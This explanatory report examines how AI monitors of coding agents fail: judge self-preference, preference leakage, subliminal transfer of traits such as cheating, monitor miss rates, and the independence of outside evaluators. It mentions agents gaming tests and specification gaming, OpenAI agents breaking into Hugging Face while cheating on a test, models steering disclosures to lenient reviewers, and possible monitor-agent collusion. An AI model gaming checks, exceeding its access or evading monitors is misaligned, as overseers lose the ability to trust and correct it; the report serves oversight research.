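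One model may also be a fine-tuned version of the other. To make a monitor, a company could take the open model it uses as an agent and train it further on examples of good and bad patches. The monitor would start with everything the agent had learned, including its misconceptions.

A third link is distillation, in which one model trains on another's outputs. Vicuna and Alpaca, two early open models, started from Meta's weights and were trained on answers from OpenAI's models.

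Finally, both models may have trained on the same third-party data. UltraFeedback, for example, is a public collection of prompts with answers by several models. Two models trained on it would both have learned from those answers, even if neither had learned from the other.

### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favours student models trained on data generated by the judge or a related model. They distinguish three cases: the judge and the data generator are the same model, one inherits from the other through fine-tuning or distillation, or both belong to the same model family.

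In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The team fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then did the same with Qwen2.5 14B. They used base versions of both because the instruction-tuned versions might already have been trained on output from another company's model. The six fine-tuned models answered 500 difficult questions from Arena-Hard and 805 requests from AlpacaEval 2.0, and the three original models judged the answers in pairs.

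If W(*i*, *j*) is the win rate that judge *j* gives to the student of model *i*, and A(*i*) is the average of the win rates that judges *i* and *j* give to that student, then

leakage score = ½ · [(W(*i*, *i*) − A(*i*)) / A(*i*) + (W(*j*, *j*) − A(*j*)) / A(*j*)]

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student 55.1% of the wins against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the two judges' average of 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2% and GPT-4o gave that student 44.9%, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above their average. The leakage score is the mean of these two differences, 18.4%.

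When there are no ties, the formula reduces to *d* / (4A(1 − A)), where *d* is the difference between the two judges' win rates for the same student. For evenly matched students it equals *d*, so the 18.4% reflects a gap of 18.3 percentage points. If one student won 90% of the time on average, the same gap would give a score of 51%.

The table shows the average score over the two sets of questions.

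| Pair of judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Like the column comparison that Awuni's team used, the score keeps the candidate fixed and changes the judge, so it cannot result from a difference in quality between the students. But it does not show which judge is biased. To find out, Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' answers to 100 questions. Gemini favoured its students most and Llama favoured its students least.

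The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama mean that these two judges largely agreed about the students. They may both have been impartial or biased in the same direction. Either way, a developer who replaced one with the other would have seen little change.

### Closer and more distant relatives

For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the team also varied the relation between the judge and the model that generated the data:

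| Relation between judge and data generator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator had trained on the judge's answers, same prompts reused | 19.3% |
| Generator had trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series (GPT-4 Turbo judges GPT-4o's student) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series (GPT-3.5 Turbo judges GPT-4o's student) | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers wrote the training data for a new Mistral model, which GPT-4o then judged. The bias hardly weakened, so a monitor might favour an agent that never trained directly on the monitor's outputs. The experiment did not test inheritance through fine-tuning.

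The older judges' weakness may partly explain the low score in the last row. GPT-3.5 was inconsistent in Panickssery's experiments, and near-random verdicts pull the leakage score towards zero no matter how closely the judge and generator are related.

The researchers took 10, 30, 50 or 70% of the 30,000 training examples from one generator and the rest from human-written answers or other models' answers. The leakage score rose with the generator's share, and the researchers found no clear threshold below which the bias disappeared.

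The training method mattered more than the choice of filler. The score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the generators only chose the better of two answers and the student learned from those choices. It was −2.7% when the team put four of a generator's answers in the student's prompt without training the student.

### Whether judges recognised their students

Li and colleagues explained to each judge what a student model was and asked whether its own student had written a given answer. Accuracy was between 41.0% and 53.2%. When shown two answers side by side, GPT-4o picked its student's answer 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%. They describe these results as close to guessing, though Llama's is far enough below 50% that Llama may have told the texts apart but attributed the wrong one to its student.

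A small classifier trained on the three students' answers identified which student had written an answer 82.4% of the time. The answers therefore contain traces of the teacher, and a judge may respond to these traces without being able to identify their source. In support of this, rewriting the answers of the GPT-4o and Gemini students to neutralise their style reduced the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralising their formatting reduced it to 9.8%.

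Paraphrasing did not help in another test, which used comparisons that people had already labelled and measured how much more often the judge wrongly favoured one side than the other. Paraphrasing raised this error bias from 17.8 to 18.7, while adjusting verdicts by the bias found on similar labelled examples lowered it to 7.3. According to the appendix, the comparisons were between GPT-4's own answers and its students', so the test may measure self-preference more than leakage.

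Leakage was weakest on mathematics and stronger on programming and writing, so a monitor that reads code may well be affected. But these judges all chose between two answers, and nobody has measured how much leakage changes the rating of a single action.

### Subliminal learning

In preference leakage, the student picks up habits that a reader could in principle see. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described how traits can pass through data that seems unrelated to those traits. The full study is *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026).

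In the main experiment, the researchers told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the replies that contained nothing but numbers and simple punctuation, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of them. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, its answer was the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

Harmful traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which makes the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and had it solve school mathematics problems. The team then kept only correct solutions whose reasoning another model judged harmless. A student trained on these solutions gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of harmless teachers. An ability also passed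 in *Beyond Owls* (2026), where a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated requests.

Cloud and colleagues prove that some transfer is almost unavoidable when teacher and student start from the same weights. A sketch of the argument treats training as a single small step. Suppose the teacher's training moves its weights by *a*. Its outputs on any text then change by about *Ja*, where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A student that starts from the original weights and trains to match the new outputs moves in the direction *JᵀJa*. The overlap between the two steps is

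*a* · *JᵀJa* = |*Ja*|²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, even if the text is only numbers. With different starting weights, the student has a different matrix and nothing guarantees an overlap. The theorem does not say how strong the effect will be after ordinary training.

In the experiments, traits passed between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same weights, but did not reliably pass between models built on different base models, such as GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5 7B.

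### Replications and limits

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the general result for animal preferences in Qwen2.5 7B. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights fixed. The effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size, disappeared when the team trained all the weights, and did not appear in Llama 3.1. It also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a Qwen student with a hidden preference for wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in its training, but in 12.9% without that prompt.

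Tang, Anand and Paulo dispute two of these limits in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). They obtained transfer while training all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M. They also found much weaker transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median gain among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting weights and data order, 19% of students did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Effects this small could explain why *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction.

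A common base mattered less when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. With this training, Tang and colleagues saw transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, but the probabilities included those for the animal's name. When they left animal names out of the training signal in a related test, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one. The method also requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which a rival company often lacks.

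### What a common base implies for a monitor

Two models built on the same base model share whatever the base learned. Subliminal learning adds a risk if they also train on each other's outputs or on those of a closely related model. For example, an earlier model that cheats on its tests might write training data for both the next agent and the next monitor. Both could acquire the tendency to cheat even if the developer removed every visible instance of cheating from the data.

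None of the experiments included a monitor, and most of the traits were preferences for animals or trees. A monitor that shares an agent's tendency to cheat might still flag cheating when asked to look for it. The results also don't suggest that a monitor picks up a trait by reading the agent's work. When Cloud and colleagues put the number lists in GPT-4.1 nano's prompt instead of training on them, the model's preferences did not shift towards the teacher's.

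### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation can link the models of competing companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The targets included coding and tool use, the work that a monitor of coding agents reviews.

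According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against rubrics so that the grades could guide another model's training. Li's results suggest that training on grades passes on less of a judge's preferences than training on full answers does, but they come from one small student model and a single round of training.

Fortune (2026) reported the claims as allegations. Anthropic names the kinds of evidence it used, such as network addresses and payment patterns, but does not publish the records. It also uses the post to argue for export controls on chips, so it has an interest in how readers interpret the campaigns.

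Even if the account is accurate, it does not show how closely the resulting models resemble Claude. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would be over 400 times the 30,000 examples in Li's experiment, but they could still be a small share of the model's training data, and leakage depended on that share. A developer who picks a Kimi or MiniMax model to monitor a Claude agent should treat the monitor and the agent as possibly related.

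In Cloud and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers, a student could acquire a teacher's abilities from unrelated data if the researchers had first matched the two networks' behaviour. They suggest that a language model that had closely imitated a rival model might likewise become more likely to pick up the rival's hidden traits, but they did not test this.

### Detecting descent from behaviour

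An outside buyer cannot see a company's account records and must look in the model itself for signs that it was derived from another model. A wrong name, such as GLM-4.5 identifying itself as Claude, is weak evidence because a model can learn a name from web pages as well as from a teacher model.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a way to test whether one model derives from another using only queries to both. The researchers evaluated it mainly on models whose developers were not trying to evade it. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) warns that methods based on similar outputs are not always reliable.

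It is hard to tell from wording alone whether one model was derived from another, because a model can express the same meaning in many ways and its wording changes with the prompt or with further training. *Stemma* (2026) therefore reduces outputs to a fixed set of options and checks whether the suspect model divides cases among them as the source model does. It reports that this distinguishes related models from unrelated ones better than earlier methods.

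Distillation does not copy the teacher's weights or architecture into the student, so an auditor needs other evidence to detect it. A classifier like Li's can help if the auditor has text from known students of each possible teacher. A teacher's developer can also add a watermark, a hidden statistical preference for certain words. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a Llama 3 8B student acquired such a watermark after training on 40,000 of its teacher's texts. But a buyer could use this method only if the company that watermarked the teacher cooperated.

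All these tests compare a suspect with a known source. They would not identify a public dataset that two models share, and a negative result rules out only the sources the auditor tested.

### What developers disclose

When a developer publishes a model's weights, an auditor can compare them with those of a suspected base model or parent. This can reveal shared bases and fine-tuning, but it reveals little about who wrote the training data. When the weights are private, a buyer depends largely on what the developer chooses to disclose.

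Li and colleagues note that most language model developers don't disclose their training data and that few pairs of teacher and student models are publicly documented. Even basic facts about a model family can be hard to find. Cloud and colleagues learned from an interview with an OpenAI developer that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 share their starting weights, while GPT-4.1 mini and nano do not. A buyer going by the names alone would have grouped the three GPT-4.1 models together.

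A buyer can ask the developer which base model it used, which models wrote or graded the training data, and which public synthetic datasets it included. The developer may not know the full answer, because web pages and public datasets contain unlabelled text by other companies' models.

Documentation can also be wrong. Tang and colleagues had planned to use a set of research models that were supposed to have different random starting weights. They discovered that the weights had not been set with different random seeds, and had to retrain two of the models.

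## The monitor's size, capability and reasoning

A developer cannot tell from a monitor's origin how well it will do the job, and must also choose how large a model to use and how long to let it reason before each verdict. Larger models usually find more faults, but in some experiments they were also more likely to prefer their own wrong answers.

### Eleven judges and seven fixed rivals

Much of the evidence on size comes from *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), whose tests with checkable answers Roytburg's team later re-ran. The study used 11 judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Every judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven rivals, from the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to GPT-4o. Earlier researchers had often given each judge different opponents, which made the judges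 hard to compare.

The questions came from MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), MMLU (1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge) and MBPP+ (short programming tasks with automatic tests). The judge saw both answers twice, once in each order, without the models' names. Each time, it chose one answer or declared a tie. If it chose different answers in the two orders, the researchers recorded a tie. If it declared a tie in only one order, they used its choice from the other.

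The researchers measured each judge's accuracy only on questions where exactly one of the two answers was right. Models that solved problems more accurately also judged more accurately, with correlations of 0.795 in mathematics, 0.708 in knowledge and 0.899 in code. Better solvers also chose their own answers more often, and those choices were mostly correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer on these questions, it was right about 97% of the time in mathematics, 84% in knowledge and 85% in code.

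Part of this result is automatic, because one of the two answers was always the judge's own. If a judge always votes for itself, its rival solves half the problems, and the two models' successes are unrelated, the judge's accuracy equals the share of problems it solves. A model that solves 90% would then score 90%, and one that solves 60% would score 60%, without either evaluating the answers. To separate judging skill from problem-solving skill, the researchers would need to have each judge compare answers by two other models.

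On knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly between its own answer and GPT-4o's in 75.6% of cases, while the much larger Qwen2.5-72B did so in 60.4%. The smaller model may have had the easier task, since its wrong answers were probably more obvious. Still, a large model's high average accuracy against weaker rivals is weak evidence of how well it would check an agent as capable as itself.

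### Fewer mistakes, but worse at catching its own

The same judges looked much less reliable when their own answer was wrong and the rival's was right. In those cases, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer 86% of the time on mathematics problems and 73% on knowledge problems. Across the 11 judges, those better at solving the problems tended to show more of this harmful self-preference, though the link was weak for code.

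One judge can be more accurate overall than another but worse at catching its own errors. In a hypothetical example, a strong judge and a weak judge each compare their own answers with a rival's on 100 questions, and exactly one of the two answers to each question is right.

| | Strong judge | Weak judge |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer right | 94 | 40 |
| Fails to choose its own right answer | 2 | 15 |
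| Own answer wrong | 6 | 60 |
| Chooses its own wrong answer | 5 | 18 |
| Overall accuracy | 93% | 67% |
| Harmful self-preference | 83% | 30% |

The strong judge makes 7 mistakes and the weak one makes 33, but the strong judge chooses its own wrong answer in five out of six cases, while the weak judge does so in fewer than one in three. Chen and colleagues measured similar rates in mathematics, with Qwen2.5-72B at 92.4% accuracy and 86.2% harmful self-preference, and Llama 3.1 8B at 66.9% and 29.5%.

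The strong judge is usually right when it chooses its own answer, so training it to do so less often could reduce its accuracy, as happened to DeepSeek-V3 in the synonym experiment. A monitor's miss rate, however, depends only on the agent's bad actions, and if the agent is the same model, those are the cases in which the judge does worst. A developer who saw only the 93% figure would therefore expect far fewer misses than would occur.

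### What the 86% figure rests on

The 86% is an unweighted average of seven rates, one for each rival. The rate was 100% against five rivals, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. Most of the 100% rates probably come from a few cases, because weak models rarely solve a problem that Qwen2.5-72B fails. In knowledge, where the average was 73%, the rate was 100% against the smallest Llama and 21% against GPT-4o.

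A weak model's correct answer may also be hard to recognise. On a multiple-choice test, a one-billion-parameter model will sometimes pick the right option for a bad reason. A judge that compares this reason with its own more careful one could wrongly choose its own answer because it seems better reasoned, even if the judge has no bias toward itself.

The published results conflict in places. One table lists a harmful rate of 100% for Qwen2.5-72B against Phi-3.5 in mathematics, while another classes every vote the model cast for itself as deserved. Both tables could be right only if there were no harmful cases to count, which would make the 100% meaningless.

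The tie rule may also make order-biased small judges look fairer than they are, as it could in the experiment by Awuni's team. Factors other than size also matter. Llama 3.3 70B is about as large as Qwen2.5-72B, but it chose its own wrong answer in only 34% of mathematics cases.

### Size after the correction for hard questions

Roytburg and colleagues avoided the tie rule by averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders. They also applied their evaluator quality baseline, which subtracts the support the judge gives to other models' wrong answers. The table shows the original harmful rates for the five Qwen judges and the surplus, in percentage points, that remained after this correction.

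| Judge | Mathematics, original rate | Mathematics, surplus | Knowledge, original rate | Knowledge, surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57.5% | −1.5 | 53.7% | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | +9.4 | 63.6% | +10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.5% | −2.8 | 68.4% | +12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0% | +12.4 | 76.0% | +17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.2% | +20.0 | 73.5% | +19.3 |

The correction makes the effect much smaller, but the larger Qwen judges still tend to show more self-preference. On knowledge questions, their surplus rises with each increase in model size. The Llama and Gemma judges follow the same pattern in knowledge and code, but none of them shows a significant surplus in mathematics at any size.

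Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest judge, gave its own wrong answers about 50% support on all three tasks, so its small surplus may reflect near-random choices rather than impartiality. Bias also does not always grow with model size, and the four-billion-parameter Gemma was an exception on HealthBench.

### Misses and false alarms in 22 monitors

The judges in these experiments chose between two answers. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, January 2026), by a team led from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, is closer to monitoring because each model reads one task and one solution and decides whether the solution contains misbehaviour. The benchmark covers 22 models and 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, each paired with a harmless solution to the same task. The examples include insecure code, answers swayed by a misleading hint, and specification gaming, in which a model exploits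 a loophole in how its success is measured.

Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and open models generally missed more than commercial ones. Models with lower miss rates tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed little but flagged more harmless work, while Qwen3-0.6B did the reverse. Despite this trade-off, a few monitors, such as GLM-4.7 and Grok 4 Fast, kept both rates fairly low.

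The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 both flagged a large share of the harmless solutions, so size alone did not prevent false alarms. When the researchers required monitors to quote evidence for each flag, the monitors missed fewer of the openly unsafe solutions but raised many more false alarms.

Special training can make a small, less skilled monitor very good at catching known faults but worse at catching faults it has not practised on. The team tested such training on Qwen3-4B, using a collection of 153,581 examples. Before training, the model missed 59% of insecure code. After training on insecure code alone, it missed none and had a false-alarm rate of 3%, but it missed 86% of specification gaming in code. After training on the whole collection, it missed 70% of specification gaming, compared with 49% before any training.

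Yang and colleagues mostly chose models that cost less than $10 per million output tokens, so the results provide little evidence about the most powerful monitors. They also did not compare monitors related to the source of the misbehaviour with unrelated ones.

### Trading skill for independence

A smaller model from the agent's family costs less to run and may show less self-preference, but it still shares the agent's lineage and probably has less knowledge. A model from another developer may have different blind spots, but it has to be capable enough to follow the agent's work. In the download example, it must recognize that a file name can contain a command and trace that name from the user's upload to the line that runs it.

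The formula for two correlated misses shows how skill and independence combine. Suppose an agent overlooks the danger in 10% of tasks and submits an unsafe patch each time. If the monitor would overlook the danger in a share *m* of all tasks, and its lapses have correlation ρ with the agent's, the share of the agent's unsafe patches that it approves is

*m* + ρ · √(0.1 · 0.9 · *m*(1 − *m*)) / 0.1

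The table applies this to four invented monitors. The 0.3 correlation for outsiders is optimistic because it is near the lowest value in the programming experiment by Nogueira's team.

| Monitor | Dangers it overlooks in general | Correlation with the agent | Agent's unsafe patches it approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong relative | 10% | 0.5 | 55% |
| Small relative | 25% | 0.5 | 90% |
| Equally strong outsider | 10% | 0.3 | 37% |
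| Weaker outsider | 25% | 0.3 | 64% |

The equally strong monitor from another model family is the best choice. If none is available, the strong same-family monitor catches more than the weaker outside monitor, despite its closer tie to the agent. With these correlations, an outside monitor could miss up to about 19% of dangers overall before it became worse than the strong same-family monitor. The small same-family monitor is both weak and closely tied to the agent, and it approves nearly everything.

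The example assumes that both relatives have the same correlation with the agent. Since strong models tend to make the same mistakes, a smaller relative's mistakes might overlap less with the agent's, and it would then do better than the table suggests. Neither the judge experiments nor *AutoMonitor-Bench* can show whether this happens, because they do not vary both the size and the family of the monitor while keeping the agent fixed. Until a developer has such results for its own agent, using a smaller relative is a doubtful way to gain independence.

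### Reasoning before the verdict

A developer can let the monitor reason for longer instead of changing its size. Chen and colleagues tested three conditions. In the first, the judges gave only a verdict. In the second, the same judges wrote a short chain of reasoning before the verdict. For the third, which tested long reasoning, the researchers replaced the judges with models built on matching Llama and Qwen bases and trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The table gives the average rate of harmful self-preference across the five judges in each condition.

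| Task | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50.2% | 29.3% | 21.7% |
| Knowledge | 65.9% | 54.1% | 48.8% |
| Code | 52.2% | 32.0% | 11.1% |

The comparison between no reasoning and short reasoning is cleaner, because the model and its answers stayed the same. In the long-reasoning condition, a different model judged its own answers, so its mistakes may have been easier to spot. The rate also falls whenever reasoning turns a vote for the judge's own wrong answer into a tie, even if the judge never recognises the right answer.

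Roytburg and colleagues repeated the short-reasoning test with their baseline and found only limited evidence that reasoning helps. In mathematics, the surplus rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from −2.8 to 18.4 for Qwen2.5-14B. They also report a rise in self-preference on knowledge questions.

Their detailed results are more favourable to reasoning than this summary. The rise on knowledge questions appears in the uncorrected scores of four of the five judges, but the corrected surplus fell for all five. Across the three tasks, it fell in 11 of 15 judge-task combinations. However, the two conditions contain very different numbers of cases, so the changes may partly reflect different questions. For example, Qwen2.5-32B had 24 mathematics cases without reasoning and 102 with it.

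Khullar and colleagues studied self-attribution bias by comparing two ratings of the same patch, rather than votes between two answers. Changing how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could use had no consistent effect on the difference between the ratings. They suggest that where the bias weakened with longer reasoning, the extra text may have made the patch seem less like the model's own recent work.

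These findings are compatible. Suppose a monitor rates a dangerous patch 6 for risk in a fresh context and 4 in the agent's conversation, and longer reasoning raises the ratings to 8 and 6. The self-attribution bias is still two points, but with a threshold of 5, the monitor now blocks the patch in both contexts. Likewise, reasoning could help a judge reject more wrong answers from every author without removing the extra support it gives its own answers. The original harmful rate would then fall while the corrected surplus stayed the same.

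The benchmark of 22 monitors also gives mixed evidence on reasoning. The "Thinking" version of Qwen3-4B missed far less misbehaviour than the "Instruct" version, but DeepSeek's reasoning model and its general model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had similar miss rates. The two Qwen versions were also trained differently, so longer reasoning may not fully explain the difference between them.

Reasoning adds tokens to every action the monitor reviews. In the mathematics test by Chen and colleagues, short reasoning averaged about 160 tokens per verdict and long reasoning about 980. Short reasoning produced most of the average reduction in harmful self-preference. In code, the larger drop came with long reasoning, but the models also changed, so it is hard to know how much of that drop a developer would get by letting an existing monitor reason for longer.

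## Independence of the organisation that runs the monitor

A developer can choose a capable monitor from an unrelated model family and still control what it reads, how strictly it judges and what happens after an alarm. In the earlier example of 100 dangerous archived patches, the monitor missed 4 with a threshold of 5. If a manager raises the threshold to 7 because alarms are delaying a release, the monitor also misses the 16 patches it rated 5 or 6, for a total of 20, whichever company trained it.

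### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Software engineers have long had terms for this problem. *Definition of IV&V*, from the Malaysian government's digital agency, Jabatan Digital Negara, describes independent verification and validation as checking by an organisation that is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. The three terms come from the engineering standard IEEE 1012, whose current edition is IEEE 1012-2024 (IEEE, 2025).

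Checkers are technically independent if they did not build the product and they form their own view of what could go wrong with it. They are managerially independent if they decide what to examine and can report without the developer's permission. They are financially independent if the developer cannot weaken the check by cutting their budget.

For a monitor, technical independence concerns who selects the model and writes its instructions. The team that built a coding agent might tell the monitor to look for stolen passwords but fail to mention command-line injection, because nobody on the team had thought of it. Managerial independence concerns who sets the alarm threshold, chooses which sessions to check and interprets the alarms. An engineer who has promised a feature by Friday is poorly placed to decide whether an alarm about it is false. Whoever pays for the monitor's computation can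 also switch to a cheaper model or check only one session in ten.

According to a National Academies Press text on outside checks, these checks should be broader when an undiscovered error would have serious consequences, but managers may reduce them because of deadlines and tight budgets. AI developers racing to release a model face both pressures.

Using an unrelated model as the monitor provides only part of technical independence. Suppose an outside team uses Claude to monitor a Claude agent, and writes the instructions and sets the alarm threshold itself. Nobody at Anthropic can suppress the alarms, but the monitor may share the agent's blind spots. If the agent's developers monitor it with a competitor's model instead, the blind spots may differ, but the developers can still ignore the monitor's findings.

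The agent should have no say in who monitors it, because Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* that models tend to report their misbehaviour to whichever reviewer seems most lenient.

### Which model monitors which

OpenAI and Anthropic both use their own models to check their own agents:

| Work under review | Monitor | Time of the check |
|---|---|---|
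| Codex's requests to act outside its restricted area | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Before the action |
| Code written by Codex | The same underlying model as Codex | Before the code is merged |
| Sessions of OpenAI's internal coding agents | GPT-5.4 Thinking | After the session |
| Actions by Claude Code | A Claude model | Before the action |

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the third arrangement. The monitor reads the agent's tool use and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and passes suspicious sessions to people for review. OpenAI's staff say that they also run older OpenAI models over the same sessions, and that a person looks at the more serious cases within 30 minutes. They prefer their most powerful model as the main monitor because the misbehaviour they see most is an excessive focus on finishing the task, and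 they have so far seen no sign of a plan to deceive. They accept that they need to watch for collusion between monitor and agent.

Adding older models gives OpenAI some variety in skill and training, but OpenAI still builds both the agent and every monitor, chooses the monitors, and reads the alarms. The arrangement dates from March 2026. If OpenAI has since moved its agents to stronger models and kept GPT-5.4 Thinking as the monitor, the monitor may now be less capable than the agents. If it has upgraded both, they are probably still closely related.

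In its R&D Automation Index, from September 2026, Anthropic also used its own models to estimate how much of its AI research Claude leads, and it acknowledged doing so. Developers likewise disclose in system cards, the reports they publish with new models, when a model helped to grade itself or a related model. Readers can then treat the results with caution, but they cannot tell how much to correct them unless someone rates a sample of the same work by other means.

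### Testing a competitor's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some safeguards to make the tests possible.

A competitor has the skill to test a model and does not depend on the developer's budget. But it gains if the developer looks careless, and it may hold back a harsh finding to avoid receiving one in return. Its models may also share errors with the ones it tests. Testing released models cannot show how the developer monitors its agents internally.

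In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, makes a broader case against testing only finished models. It argues that some of the gravest risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. The danger also depends on whether the company's monitors cover every deployment and how its staff respond to an alarm. Nobody can learn either of these things by sending prompts to a finished model.

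### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Three outsiders investigated the incident during a short visit: two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit.

According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three first had two days on site and later returned twice, for six days in total. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgment than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

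Mother Jones concludes that the study was incomplete. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it is not neutral, but the investigators themselves reported the main limitation. Their experience also shows that outside investigators may need AI monitors of their own. If they use models from the family under investigation, they reintroduce one of the ties that an outside investigation should avoid.

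### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He committed Anthropic to this at once, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

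Anthropic does not give every evaluator these terms. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier, which adds employee-like access.

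OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The terms vary by assessor, and the table compares three of the arrangements at the two companies.

| Evaluator | Staff and time | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | No customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture | Anthropic cannot block a report but can require redactions in predefined categories |
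| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and records; OpenAI approves which employees it may interview | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

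Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It will report which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted version of the report, so at least one body above the company's management will see the evidence.

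Apollo can also publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the rule quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Suppose an engineer mentions that a team switched off a monitor for a week. If Apollo can see the gap in the logs, it can report it. If there are no logs and OpenAI declines to confirm what the engineer said, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

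The rules may also discourage employees from speaking. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee outside the approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

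A month earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who have heard both accounts may hesitate to talk to outside evaluators.

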